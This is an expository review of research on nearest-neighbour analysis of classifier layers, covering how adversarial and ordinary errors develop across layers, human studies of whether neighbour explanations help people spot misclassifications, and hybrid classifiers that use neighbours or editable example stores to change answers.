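Papernot and McDaniel give a general argument for looking at every layer. They say an input starts out in the correct class because the input is itself a representation. If the network misclassifies it, one of the layers must have moved it closer to the wrong class.

A photograph's nearest neighbours in raw pixels are a poor guide to its class, because the photographs most similar to a dog photograph in their pixels may show something else entirely. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) studied 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*. In the raw pixels, the photographs formed two main groups, roughly the light ones and the dark ones. The researchers then found each photograph's 30 nearest neighbours at layers throughout ResNet152, a very deep image classifier. The share of neighbours from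 the photograph's own class was near zero for most of the network and only 0.10 at layer 142, but rose to 0.72 by the end.

In some of the earlier layers, a few very simple images, such as dots on a plain background, were neighbours of most of the photographs. One of them was a neighbour of 75,663 of the 90,000. So even correctly classified photographs usually start with neighbours from other classes, and a misclassified photograph may have no layer at which its neighbours change from the correct class to a wrong one.

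Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, provide similar evidence without using neighbours. They attached six small trained classifiers to the internal layers of each of several image networks. For up to about half of the ordinary images that a network misclassified, at least one of its internal classifiers gave the right answer.

When the neighbours start out in the correct class and end up in the wrong one, the correct class must lose its majority at some layer, but the share of neighbours with the correct label may change very little there. Suppose that share is 80%, 65%, 52%, 48%, 20% and 5% at six successive layers. The correct class loses its majority between the third and fourth layers, where the share changes least. Papernot and McDaniel describe the neighbours of adversarial examples as changing gradually.

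How gradual the change is depends on the network and on what one measures. Doimo and colleagues found that replacing half of an image's neighbours took 20 to 30 layers in the middle of ResNet152, while layer 142 alone replaced almost half. They also found a sharp late rise in same-class neighbours in the other networks they tested. A sudden change of labels near the output is therefore normal in networks like these and isn't in itself a sign of an error.

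In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured how far each layer's representation of an adversarial image was from that of the original image, and how much this distance grew from one layer to the next. In 87.5% of adversarial cases, at least one increase exceeded a limit they had set using harmless changes to images, compared with 3.6% of cases with harmless changes. On average, the largest increase made up about 70% of the total. This suggests that most of the growth happens in a few layers, but it doesn't show where the neighbours' labels change, because an image's representation can move a long way and still be among examples of its own class.

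*Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) found a similar pattern by drawing two-dimensional maps of the representations. In one network, original and altered images mostly overlapped up to a particular layer, began to separate at the next, and hardly overlapped at the last.

### A 6 that becomes a 5

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, took a handwritten 6 from MNIST, altered it in four ways, and displayed the five nearest neighbours of the original and each altered version at the four layers of a DkNN. All 20 neighbours of the original are 6s. The neighbours of the altered versions are still mostly 6s at the first layer, but they are mostly 5s at later layers and almost all 5s at the last.

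The first-layer result is notable because two of the four versions came from an attack designed to change the first layer's representation. One of those two failed to change DkNN's answer, even though its nearest neighbours at the last layer were almost all 5s. There were presumably enough 6s at the other layers to win the vote. The display is less clear-cut than it seems, because one of the attacks partly erased the line that distinguishes a 6 from a 5, and a person might also hesitate over the resulting image.

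A single digit can't show how common this pattern is. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, tested 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images, though they compared each image with the average of every class instead of with individual neighbours. The network classified only 4.9% of the images correctly, but at three of its earlier layers the nearest class average was the correct one for more than 35%. So an adversarial image is often still closest to its correct class in the middle of the network, but far from always. Some of the failures may not be due to the attack, because these layers don't separate the classes perfectly for unaltered images either.

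### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, summarise an input's path through the network as one number, the prediction depth. They place nearest-neighbour classifiers, called probes, at the input, after a series of layers and at the softmax output. Each probe classifies the input by a vote among its 30 nearest neighbours. The prediction depth is the earliest point from which every probe gives the same answer as the network.

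Suppose five probes, numbered from 0 at the input, output "cat", "dog", "cat", "dog" and "dog", and the network outputs "dog". The prediction depth is 3. The "dog" at probe 1 doesn't count because probe 2 outputs "cat". If all five probes had output "dog", the depth would be 0. The definition uses the network's output, whether or not it is correct, so a wrong output can also have a depth of 0.

Baldock and colleagues tested three types of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a dataset of clothing pictures. For each combination of network type and dataset, they trained 250 networks, leaving out a different random tenth of the training data each time. Every image was therefore a training example for most of the networks and a new input for the others.

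Images with a low prediction depth were more likely to be classified correctly, and networks trained on different parts of the data agreed on them more often. Their answers also settled earlier in training. In one type of network trained on CIFAR-10, images with a higher prediction depth tended to need a smaller adversarial change to alter the answer. The correlation between depth and the logarithm of the estimated smallest such change was −0.69.

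An image can have very different depths as a training example and as a new input. Baldock and colleagues use this to distinguish four extreme cases, which they illustrate with the birds in CIFAR-10:

| Depth as a new input | Depth as a training example | Type of image | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds flying against a blue sky, which look like aeroplanes |
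| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

Mislabelled images behave like images that look like a different class. If someone labels a picture of an aeroplane "bird", a network that hasn't trained on it will quickly and consistently classify it as "aeroplane". A network that has trained on it may learn to classify it as "bird", but only in its later layers. Baldock and colleagues confirmed this by giving 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. The neighbours of these images tended to indicate the original class at earlier layers and the random label at later ones.

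This makes it hard to clean a dataset using prediction depth alone. A correctly labelled bird that looks like an aeroplane has much the same profile as a mislabelled aeroplane, and Baldock and colleagues warn that removing apparent label errors could also remove rare but valid examples. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) still uses prediction depth to measure how hard an image is, but combines it with other measures, such as how often the network forgets the correct answer during training.

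### Ordinary and adversarial errors compared

Baldock and colleagues also followed the 100 most extreme CIFAR-10 images of each type through the layers. Images that look like a different class had neighbours from the wrong class at every probe, starting with the raw pixels. Images that are ambiguous without their label had neighbours from the correct class at first and from the wrong class later. The probe at layer 4 classified 98% of this second group correctly, while the full network classified 25% correctly.

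The way the images were selected partly guarantees the 98%, which makes it less impressive. An image has a low depth as a training example only if its neighbours already indicate the label that the network learned for it, which is nearly always the dataset label. Selecting such images therefore favours those whose early neighbours are likely to be right. Nobody can make this selection for a new input, because its label is unknown.

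Other studies give examples of both patterns. *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes an unaltered handwritten 9 that a network classified as a 5. The image's neighbours were all 9s at one hidden layer and a mix of 9s and 5s at the next, much like those of Sitawarin and Wagner's altered 6. By contrast, *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova, 2025) describes a picture of a truck with no visible cabin that a network classified as a ship at a very low prediction depth.

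The typical profiles are:

| Input | Neighbours at early layers | Neighbours at the last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy image | Correct class | Correct class |
| Ordinary error, looks like a different class | Wrong class | Wrong class |
| Ordinary error, ambiguous without its label | Mostly the correct class | Wrong class |
| Adversarial example | Often the correct class, but with more labels than usual | Wrong class |

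The last two rows are so similar that a move from the correct class to the wrong one can't show that someone has tampered with an image. This is a problem for detectors that use layer profiles to flag attacks. Someone checking a new input also doesn't know which class is correct, so if the neighbours change from cats to dogs, they can't tell whether the network has made a mistake or corrected one. Many of the ambiguous images in Baldock and colleagues' tests had few neighbours from the correct class at first but were classified correctly in the end.

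In language models, the layer at which an answer settles is an even weaker sign of whether it is wrong. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, measured prediction depth in five models answering multiple-choice questions. They used a trained tool that converts each layer's state into probabilities for the possible answers, rather than using neighbours. Right and wrong answers settled at similar layers, though wrong ones tended to settle slightly later. The correlation between being wrong and settling later was positive in 81 of the 85 combinations of model and task, but never reached 0.5.

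### From a change of labels to a cause

An error may begin in an earlier layer than the one where the neighbours' labels change. For example, an early layer could lose the small stroke that distinguishes a 6 from a 5 while the nearest neighbours of an image of a 6 are still 6s. A later layer that depends on the stroke would then place the image among the 5s, even though that later layer was working normally.

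A layer can also contain information about an image's class that the labels of the image's nearest neighbours don't show. Baldock and colleagues compared their nearest-neighbour probes with logistic regression, which separates classes with flat boundaries. After the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network, logistic regression could already separate all the training images by class, while the probes were much less accurate. Separating training images is easier than classifying new ones, but the result shows that classes can be separable before they form clusters. Later layers may therefore be able to use information about the correct class even when most of an image's neighbours belong to other classes.

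Finding the cause would require changing something inside the network and checking whether the answer changes. For an adversarial example, a useful test would replace the outputs of only some neurons in a layer with their values for the original image, to see which neurons carry the error forward. Replacing the layer's whole output would not show this. In a simple chain of layers, everything afterwards depends only on that output, so the original answer would return whichever layer was chosen.

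Ordinary errors are harder to test this way because there is usually no correctly classified version of the same image. Researchers can edit the image instead. Meng and colleagues suggest that the missing cabin made the truck look like a ship, but say that such explanations need further testing. One test would be to add a cabin to the picture and run it through the network again.

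## Whether neighbours help people notice errors

The misread 6 is easy to diagnose because readers already know that the network got it wrong. Someone using a classifier usually has to decide whether its answer is right from only the input, the answer and perhaps a few training examples. Experiments with such people test whether they catch the network's errors, whether they can predict its answers to other inputs, or whether they like and trust the explanation. A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of a good result on the others, since a person can like an explanation and accept a wrong answer because of it.

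### Liking an explanation and predicting the network

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, asked people which explanations they preferred. Each question showed an input, the network's answer and two explanations of different types. Of the six types, one showed the training examples closest to the input at a late hidden layer, and the other five pointed to the parts of the input that affected the answer. The study collected 4,970 usable choices from 455 people. The table shows how often people chose each type when it was offered.

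| Input | Training examples | Most popular alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 89.6% | 50.8% |
| Heartbeat recordings | 84.8% | 42.0% |
| Spoken words | 70.9% | 48.1% |
| Tweets | 43.7% | 70.4% |

Examples did badly only for tweets, where the nearest examples could seem unrelated to the input. Wallace and colleagues had the same problem with film reviews.

These figures measure only preference. Jeyakumar and colleagues assumed that most participants couldn't judge a heartbeat recording themselves, so they included the correct label in the attention-check questions. People who can't tell a normal heartbeat from an abnormal one may still like seeing similar recordings, but that doesn't mean they would notice a wrong diagnosis.

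Examples can also make a system seem more capable. *EUCA* (2021) describes an experiment by Cai and colleagues with 1,150 people on a website where a computer guesses what they are drawing. Those who saw similar drawings felt they understood the system better and rated its abilities more highly. Trust also depends on the task. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of such experiments, mentions one in which people trusted examples more than rules in a simplified stand-in task, but trusted rules more when making real decisions.

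To test whether people can predict a network's behaviour, researchers show them some of its answers, with or without explanations, and ask what it will answer for new images. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) used heatmaps as the explanations. The heatmaps helped people learn some of the features that the network responded to, but helped them very little in predicting its answers. In the experiments below, people judge an answer that the network has already given, so none of these experiments tests whether neighbours help people predict its answers.

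### Why close neighbours can be persuasive

Most of these experiments show people only the nearest training examples in the predicted class. When the prediction is wrong, these are the members of the wrong class closest to the input in the network's hidden layer. For the misread 6, the program searches thousands of 0s and returns the few that look most like a 6. Ordinary 0s would make the mistake obvious, but they are too far from the input to be shown. A larger training set can make this worse because it is more likely to contain a lookalike in the wrong class.

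*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments, with 349 people in total, on the effect of showing neighbours. Participants saw handwritten digits with the network's answers and rated how correct each answer was, from 1 to 5. Some also saw the three nearest neighbours found by the twin-system method, while the others saw three unrelated digits with their labels, so that both groups had the same amount to look at. Participants who saw neighbours rated wrong answers as more correct, with an average of 1.82 against 1.62 in the first experiment and 1.40 against 1.24 in the second. Neighbours made no reliable difference to the ratings of correct answers. Ford and Keane wrote in a later paper that Kenny, Ford, Quinn and Keane (2021) also found that neighbours made errors seem more correct.

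The effect is small, and people in both groups clearly recognised most of the errors. A slightly higher rating may be reasonable. For example, the neighbours of the misread 6, one of the sample items, show that the mistake had an understandable cause.

Neighbours didn't affect people's trust in the system as a whole, but the error rate did. In the first experiment, 3%, 30% or 60% of the answers were wrong, and people who saw the 3% error rate were the most confident in the system.

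### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

Everyone in those experiments could read the digits. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) tested people on both familiar digits and digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. The 96 participants were native English speakers living in Britain, Ireland or the United States. They rated 21 answers for familiar digits and 21 for Kannada digits, and nine in each set were wrong. Before each set they saw a typical, labelled image of every digit, and every answer came with three neighbours.

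| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers judged correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong answers judged wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average correctness rating of wrong answers | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Average helpfulness rating of neighbours for wrong answers | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The published counts for correct answers leave out participants who chose the middle of the scale. If the counts for wrong answers do too, the remaining participants accepted Kannada errors more often than they rejected them. Yet they rated the neighbours for these errors as at least as helpful as those for errors on familiar digits. Users' helpfulness ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them.

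Ford and Keane conclude that seeing neighbours didn't make people better at finding errors in the unfamiliar script. The experiment can't establish this, because every participant saw neighbours. Participants caught 43% of the errors, but they might have caught more or fewer without the neighbours.

### Choosing typical examples

If lookalikes from the wrong class are misleading, one remedy is to show typical members of that class. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, propose a way to find them:

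1. For each training image, LIME identifies the patches that most affect the network's answer.
2. For each class, the program combines the patches from 1,000 images and keeps those that recur in similar places.
3. It blanks out each remaining patch in many images of the class, measures how much the network's confidence changes, and discards patches that make little difference.
4. It sorts the rest into seven groups by shape, keeps the most important patch in each, and removes any that largely overlap.
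5. It makes a prototype of the class by taking the median brightness of each pixel over all the training images in the class.
6. When the network classifies a new image, the program compares the training images in the predicted class with the prototype, looking only at the chosen patches. It shows the three that differ least.

The difference in the last step is

$$L = \rho \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert M^i \odot (N - P_c)\rVert^2$$

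where $N$ is a training image and $P_c$ is the prototype of class $c$. Each mask $M^i$ keeps the pixels inside one patch and sets the others to zero. The constant ρ doesn't affect the ranking.

Suppose the patches cover only two pixels, where the prototype has brightness 1.0 and 0.0. A typical training image with values 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and an unusual one with values 0.4 and 0.6 scores 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. If the network wrongly puts an image with values 0.4 and 0.5 in this class, a search for the closest pixels would return the unusual training image, which makes the network's answer look plausible. Feature-guided selection returns the typical one, and the person can see that it doesn't match.

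The new image affects the formula's choice of examples only through its predicted class, so if the program ranks the whole class, every digit classified as a 4 gets the same three examples. These may be good for catching errors, but they are no longer neighbours of the input and are less useful for explaining what went wrong. For the 6 misclassified as a 0, the method would show three ordinary 0s, and nobody would discover the odd-looking 0s in the training data.

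To test the method, Ford and Keane randomly assigned 98 native English speakers to two groups. Everyone judged 36 Kannada digits, half of them misclassified, with three training examples beside each digit. One group saw ordinary neighbours from the twin-system method, and the other saw feature-guided examples.

| | Ordinary neighbours | Feature-guided examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness rating, wrong answers | 2.83 | 2.49 |
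| Average correctness rating, correct answers | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Accurate judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Mistaken judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Time per digit | 15.68 seconds | 12.93 seconds |
| Average helpfulness rating, wrong answers | 3.27 | 3.11 |

Feature-guided examples made people more doubtful about wrong answers without making them doubt correct ones. Ford and Keane report the gain in accuracy only for all 36 digits together. If it came entirely from the 18 misclassified digits, people caught about 10 percentage points more of those. But people who saw these examples still gave wrong answers an average rating of 2.49, only halfway between "disagree" and neutral, so they were often unsure about errors.

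People may have answered faster because typical examples are easier to compare with the input, or because they saw the same examples repeatedly. If the method always chose the same three examples for a class, people would have seen each set about six times, since there were 36 digits and six classes.

The two groups didn't differ significantly in how helpful they found the examples, how much they trusted the system or how satisfied they were with it. Ford and Keane suggest this may be an advantage, because people made better judgements without trusting the system more in a domain they didn't understand.

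Both groups saw examples, so the study can't show whether either kind is better than no explanation. Ordinary neighbours may have made people worse at spotting errors, and feature-guided examples may only have undone some of the harm. Kannada digits are also unusually well suited to the method because they are centred and have plain backgrounds. The median of a thousand dog photographs would be a blur, and Ford and Keane accept that the method may work less well on natural images.

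### Comparisons with heatmaps and with no neighbours

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) included a group without neighbours. They asked 320 laypeople to accept or reject a network's answers for either ImageNet photographs of all kinds or photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the network's confidence. Some also saw one of three kinds of heatmap, and others saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. In each dataset, the network had classified a third of the images correctly and a third wrongly, and the rest were adversarial examples.

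| | Confidence only | Confidence and neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of photograph | 72.4% | 76.1% |
| Dog breeds | 61.7% | 57.2% |

The figures give the share of images that people judged accurately. People did better with neighbours than with any heatmap on photographs of all kinds, but significantly worse than with confidence alone on dog breeds. Familiarity probably explains most of this. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, which people can notice without training. When it confused two breeds, the neighbours often looked almost identical to the dog in the photograph, and most people didn't know which details to check.

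The result for dogs reverses when the mix of images changes. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how people would do on the original collection of dog photographs, which has no adversarial examples and which the network mostly classifies correctly. Neighbours gave the best result, at 82.9%. A program that accepted every answer above a fixed confidence reached 81.1%, and people with heatmaps or confidence alone did worse than the program. If neighbours make people more likely to accept answers, they will help when most answers are right and hurt when most are wrong.

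Before each question, everyone, including the group without neighbours, read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three random training images from it that the network had classified correctly with high confidence. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding neighbours to fairly typical examples. For dog breeds, the neighbours made people less accurate, which fits the results of feature-guided selection.

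Neighbours also did better in a smaller test with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who used neighbours judged 76.7% of the images accurately, against 68.0% for the five who used heatmaps. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, asked 501 people to decide whether to trust a network's identification of wild mushrooms, a task in which mistakes can be fatal. Seeing neighbours improved people's decisions more than seeing heatmaps or explanations based on the concepts that individual neurons respond to. The effects varied from one mushroom to another, however, and explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong answer or to trust a correct one. The average benefit in such a study therefore depends partly on which items the researchers include.

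*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) reports a larger experiment with 709 laypeople. One part used photographs of 200 bird species, and half of the classifier's answers were wrong. A third group saw neighbours chosen by comparing small patches of the images, with boxes around the five best-matching pairs of patches.

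| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41.2% | 89.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 33.2% | 96.3% |
| Neighbours with matching patches marked | 53.5% | 86.0% |

With ordinary neighbours, people rejected 8 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and about 6 points fewer of the correct ones. They seem to have become more trusting in general rather than much worse at telling right from wrong. The marked patches had the opposite effect, perhaps because some matches were on the background and gave people a reason to doubt the answer. Overall accuracy was 69.7% with the marks and 65.7% among other participants who saw the same neighbours without them.

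In the 2022 experiment, people judged 75.8% of the answers for ImageNet photographs accurately with neighbours and 81.6% without an explanation, which appears to contradict the 2021 experiment. But each group in 2022 worked with a different classifier, and therefore with different images and errors, and some classifiers' errors may have been easier to spot. The 2021 experiment is better evidence about the effect of neighbours because every group judged the same network's answers to the same set of images. The 2022 results for birds have the same weakness as those for ImageNet.

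### Showing examples from several classes

Another way to avoid one-sided evidence is to show neighbours from other classes that the network ranked as likely. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tested this with bird photographs and 60 people from their own institution. Thirty-three saw five neighbours from the predicted class. The other 27 saw the nearest neighbour from each of the five classes that the network ranked as most likely. If the network mislabels an elegant tern as a Caspian tern, the second group may also see an elegant tern and notice that it is a better match.

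People who saw only the predicted class rejected 22.3% of the wrong answers, and those who saw five classes rejected 49.3%. The people who saw five classes also accepted fewer of the correct answers, 79.8% instead of 91.0%. Overall accuracy still rose from 54.6% to 64.6%, partly because half of the answers in the test were wrong.

In ordinary use, the classifier was right about 88.6% of the time. If people behaved the same way with 1,000 ordinary photographs, 114 of which the network had misclassified, the results would be roughly these:

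| Neighbours shown | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class only | 25 | 89 | 80 |
| Five most likely classes | 56 | 58 | 179 |

Showing people five classes would help them catch 31 more errors, but they would also reject 99 more correct answers. That may be worthwhile if rejected answers only go to an expert for another look. If people replace the network's answer with their own guess, they could easily introduce more errors than they remove.

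## Hybrid classifiers that let neighbours change the answer

DkNN uses the neighbours to decide every answer, which barely changed accuracy on ordinary images. Other hybrids use the neighbours only when the network's confidence is low, give them a small weight in each answer, or replace the network's output layer with a lookup of labelled examples. In every case, the neighbours can correct an error only if they add information that the network's answer doesn't reflect.

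### Falling back on neighbours when confidence is low

Rajani and colleagues keep the network's answer if its softmax confidence is above a threshold τ, and otherwise take a vote among the nearest training examples at the last layer:

$$y = \begin{cases} \arg\max p_{\text{network}} & \text{if } \max p_{\text{network}} > \tau \\ \arg\max p_{\text{neighbours}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Closer neighbours count for more. If $d_i$ is the squared distance to neighbour $i$, its weight is

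$$w_i = \frac{e^{-d_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}$$

and a label's probability is the total weight of the neighbours that have it. The temperature $T$ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. Suppose the nearest neighbour is labelled "entailment" and has a squared distance of 1, and the next two are labelled "contradiction" and have squared distances of 2 and 4. With $T$ = 1, "entailment" wins with 0.71 of the weight. With $T$ = 10, the three neighbours count almost equally, and "contradiction" wins with 0.62.

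The neighbours' vote might correct errors because it can follow a curved boundary between classes, whereas the output layer's boundaries are always flat. If a small group of entailment examples lies on the wrong side of a flat boundary, a new example in the middle of that group can still get the right label from the vote.

Rajani and colleagues chose the thresholds using validation data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

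| Test set | Model | Threshold | Network alone | With fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, original | BERT | 0.74 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| SNLI, original | RoBERTa | 0.55 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| SNLI, augmented | BERT | 0.53 | 70.5 | 71.0 |
| SNLI, augmented | RoBERTa | 0.40 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| Adversarial NLI | BERT | 0.95 | 47.2 | 48.5 |
| Adversarial NLI | RoBERTa | 0.96 | 44.4 | 47.9 |
| HANS | BERT | 0.84 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
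| HANS | RoBERTa | 0.62 | 59.3 | 59.6 |

On the original SNLI, the fallback gave BERT about ten more correct answers out of 9,824, and RoBERTa gained nothing. The one large gain was for RoBERTa on Adversarial NLI, with about 112 more correct answers out of 3,200. People wrote hard questions for this dataset over three rounds, looking for ones that the best model so far would get wrong, rather than making small perturbations to existing examples. The gain is therefore evidence that neighbours help with difficult questions, but not much evidence about resistance to adversarial examples.

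RoBERTa also had more room than usual to improve there, since this was the only dataset on which it did worse than BERT. It remained slightly behind even with the fallback. The neighbours determined the answer whenever RoBERTa's confidence was below the threshold of 0.96.

HANS contains sentence pairs made from templates to catch models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if they share the same words. For one type of pair where the second sentence doesn't follow, the fallback raised BERT's accuracy from 18.2% to 24.6%. But BERT's overall accuracy stayed at 52.4%, so it must have lost about as many correct answers elsewhere as it gained.

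The rule can't correct confident errors. With a threshold of 0.55, a wrong answer given with 90% confidence stands, whatever labels the neighbours have. *Revisiting k-NN for Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) uses the neighbours during training, to focus it on the examples that the neighbours' vote gets wrong.

### Averaging the network's outputs

Schneider (2023), in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, lets the neighbours influence every answer, but only slightly. The method runs the input $x$ and its three nearest training examples through the network and averages the outputs:

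$$0.88\, f(x) + 0.12 \cdot \frac{f(n_1) + f(n_2) + f(n_3)}{3}$$

The class with the highest average wins. The neighbours' labels play no direct part, because the method uses the network's outputs for them.

Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.52 for "dog" and 0.48 for "cat", and gives its three neighbours an average of 0.95 for "cat". The new score for "cat" is 0.88 × 0.48 + 0.12 × 0.95 = 0.54, so the answer changes from "dog" to "cat". If the outputs are probabilities, the neighbours can't change the answer when the network's top class leads by more than about 14 percentage points.

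Schneider justifies the method by arguing that training examples of the same class form dense clusters with sparse regions between them. The boundary between classes runs through a sparse region, so its exact position depends on a few training examples and is likely to be somewhat arbitrary. Averaging smooths the boundary. Consistent with this, the inputs whose answers changed were on average further from their neighbours than those whose answers stayed the same.

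The biggest gain was for VGG-13, a small network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Its accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.2% with the weights above, and doubling the neighbours' share to 24% raised it to 53.6%. Using the neighbours' outputs alone lowered accuracy to 44.8%. For another small network, ResNet-10, using the neighbours alone worked about as well as the average, so the best weight depends on the network.

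On ImageNet, the method raised the accuracy of three well-trained networks by only 0.05 to 0.1 percentage points, or 27 to 49 images out of 50,000. About 99% of the answers stayed the same and roughly 500 changed per network, so most of the changes must have either replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled each other out. The small networks had trained without data augmentation (random crops, rotations and similar changes to the training images), which probably left them with more errors that smoothing could fix.

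Averaging helped more when the training data contained wrong labels. When Schneider shuffled 32% of the CIFAR-10 labels before training, VGG-13's gain rose from 0.8 to 2.6 points. A mislabelled image can still lie near correctly labelled images of the same kind, so their outputs can offset some of the effect of the wrong label.

### Classifying from an editable store

Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, do without a trained output layer. They use DINOv2, an image network that learned without labels, to compute representations of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, and store them with their labels. To classify a new image, the program finds the stored images with the highest cosine similarity and takes a weighted vote. A neighbour's weight depends only on its rank:

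$$w_i = \frac{1}{2 + \text{rank}_i}$$

Equal votes give distant neighbours too much influence, and weighting votes by rank reduces this problem. When the number of neighbours rose from 10 to 100, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 81.4% with equal votes, but only from 83.5% to 83.3% with rank weights.

*Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) tests the same approach with newer networks, including SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text. The paper also gives a figure for EVA-02, a strong conventional classifier.

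| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|
| DINOv2, single nearest image | 81.1 |
| DINOv2, rank-weighted vote | 83.6 |
| DINOv2 with a trained linear output layer | 86.3 |
| SigLIP 2, equal vote of 9 neighbours | 86.6 |
| DINOv2 neighbours, with Gemini 1.5 Flash choosing the label | 88.5 |
| EVA-02 | 90.1 |

The vote was 2.7 points less accurate than a trained output layer using the same representations. The gap was 12.5 points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are hard for image classifiers, where the vote reached 58.8% and the output layer 71.3%. On ordinary ImageNet images, Gemini was more accurate than either when it received the input along with 50 neighbours and their labels, but it reached only 69.6% without the neighbours.

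People can change a store without retraining anything. If the misread 6 has mislabelled 0s among its neighbours, someone can correct their labels, delete them or add more similar 6s, and the change affects the next vote. Geirhos and colleagues added 64 new classes this way. The system classified 87.4% of the new images correctly, and its accuracy on the original classes stayed at 83.6%.

They also automated the search for bad examples. The program classifies every stored image using the other stored images and counts how often each neighbour contributes to a wrong answer. It then multiplies the weight of any neighbour that contributed to $\nu$ wrong answers by $1.75/(1+\nu)$, but leaves the weight unchanged if the neighbour contributed to none.

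Suppose the five nearest neighbours of the misread 6 are labelled 0, 0, 0, 6 and 6, from nearest to farthest. Their rank weights are 0.33, 0.25, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.14, so 0 wins by 0.78 to 0.31. If the first two 0s have each contributed to ten wrong answers, their weights fall to 0.05 and 0.04. The total for 0 then falls to 0.29, so the answer changes to 6.

Reducing weights like this raised accuracy on ImageNet from 83.6% to 84.1%, which is about 250 more images classified correctly out of 50,000. Deleting the 26,257 worst images instead raised it only to 83.7%, presumably because many of them were useful for other inputs.

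Editing works best when the fault is in the stored data. Volkov and colleagues found that ImageNet's class for rams (male sheep) also contains wild bighorn sheep, which have their own class. Relabelling them would remove a source of errors. In the "canoe" class, the test images show only kayaks while the training images show various boats, so adding labelled kayaks to the store might help.

An image deleted from the store can still affect the representations if the network trained on it. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, avoid this by training the network only on abstract shapes and textures generated by computer programs. Real images appear only in the store, so deleting one removes its influence completely.

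This lowers accuracy on ImageNet, where the system reached 37.9%. The same kind of network reached 47.3% after training on Places, a collection of scene photographs, and 68.9% after training on ImageNet itself. On flowers, however, the abstract images gave 75.2%, compared with 59.5% for Places.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also checked the effect of deleting a single ImageNet training image from the store. Fewer than 0.6% of the images changed the answer for any test image when deleted. Small edits are therefore unlikely to have unwanted side effects, but deleting one bad example will also rarely correct an error unless the vote was close.

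A store can hold past mistakes as well as correct examples. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) reports that 94.2% of the errors a model for images and text made when telling similar classes apart repeated a confusion already on record, such as calling a song sparrow a fox sparrow. The method uses the model's first answer to look up past mistakes of the same kind and gives them to the model as examples. But the first answer alone doesn't show whether the model has made a mistake, because an image of a real fox sparrow can lead to the same lookup.

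### When the neighbours repeat the error

If the last hidden layer places a 6 among the 0s, a vote of its nearest neighbours there repeats the network's error, because the vote and the network's answer both depend on that layer's representation. *DNN or k-NN* (Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro, 2018) compared a network's answers with a vote of the 30 nearest neighbours at its last hidden layer. For deep networks, the two agreed on nearly 100% of test images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

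When the neighbours' vote agrees this closely with the network, it can correct few of the network's errors. Suppose a network is right about 95% of images and the vote agrees with it on 99%. Even if the vote were right every time they differed, it would correct only one error in five.

Using an earlier layer can help a little. The reported results mostly favour earlier layers, although Schneider writes that deeper ones tend to work better. For ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10, averaging with neighbours from the layer just before the output gained nothing, while neighbours from before the last block of layers gained 1 point.

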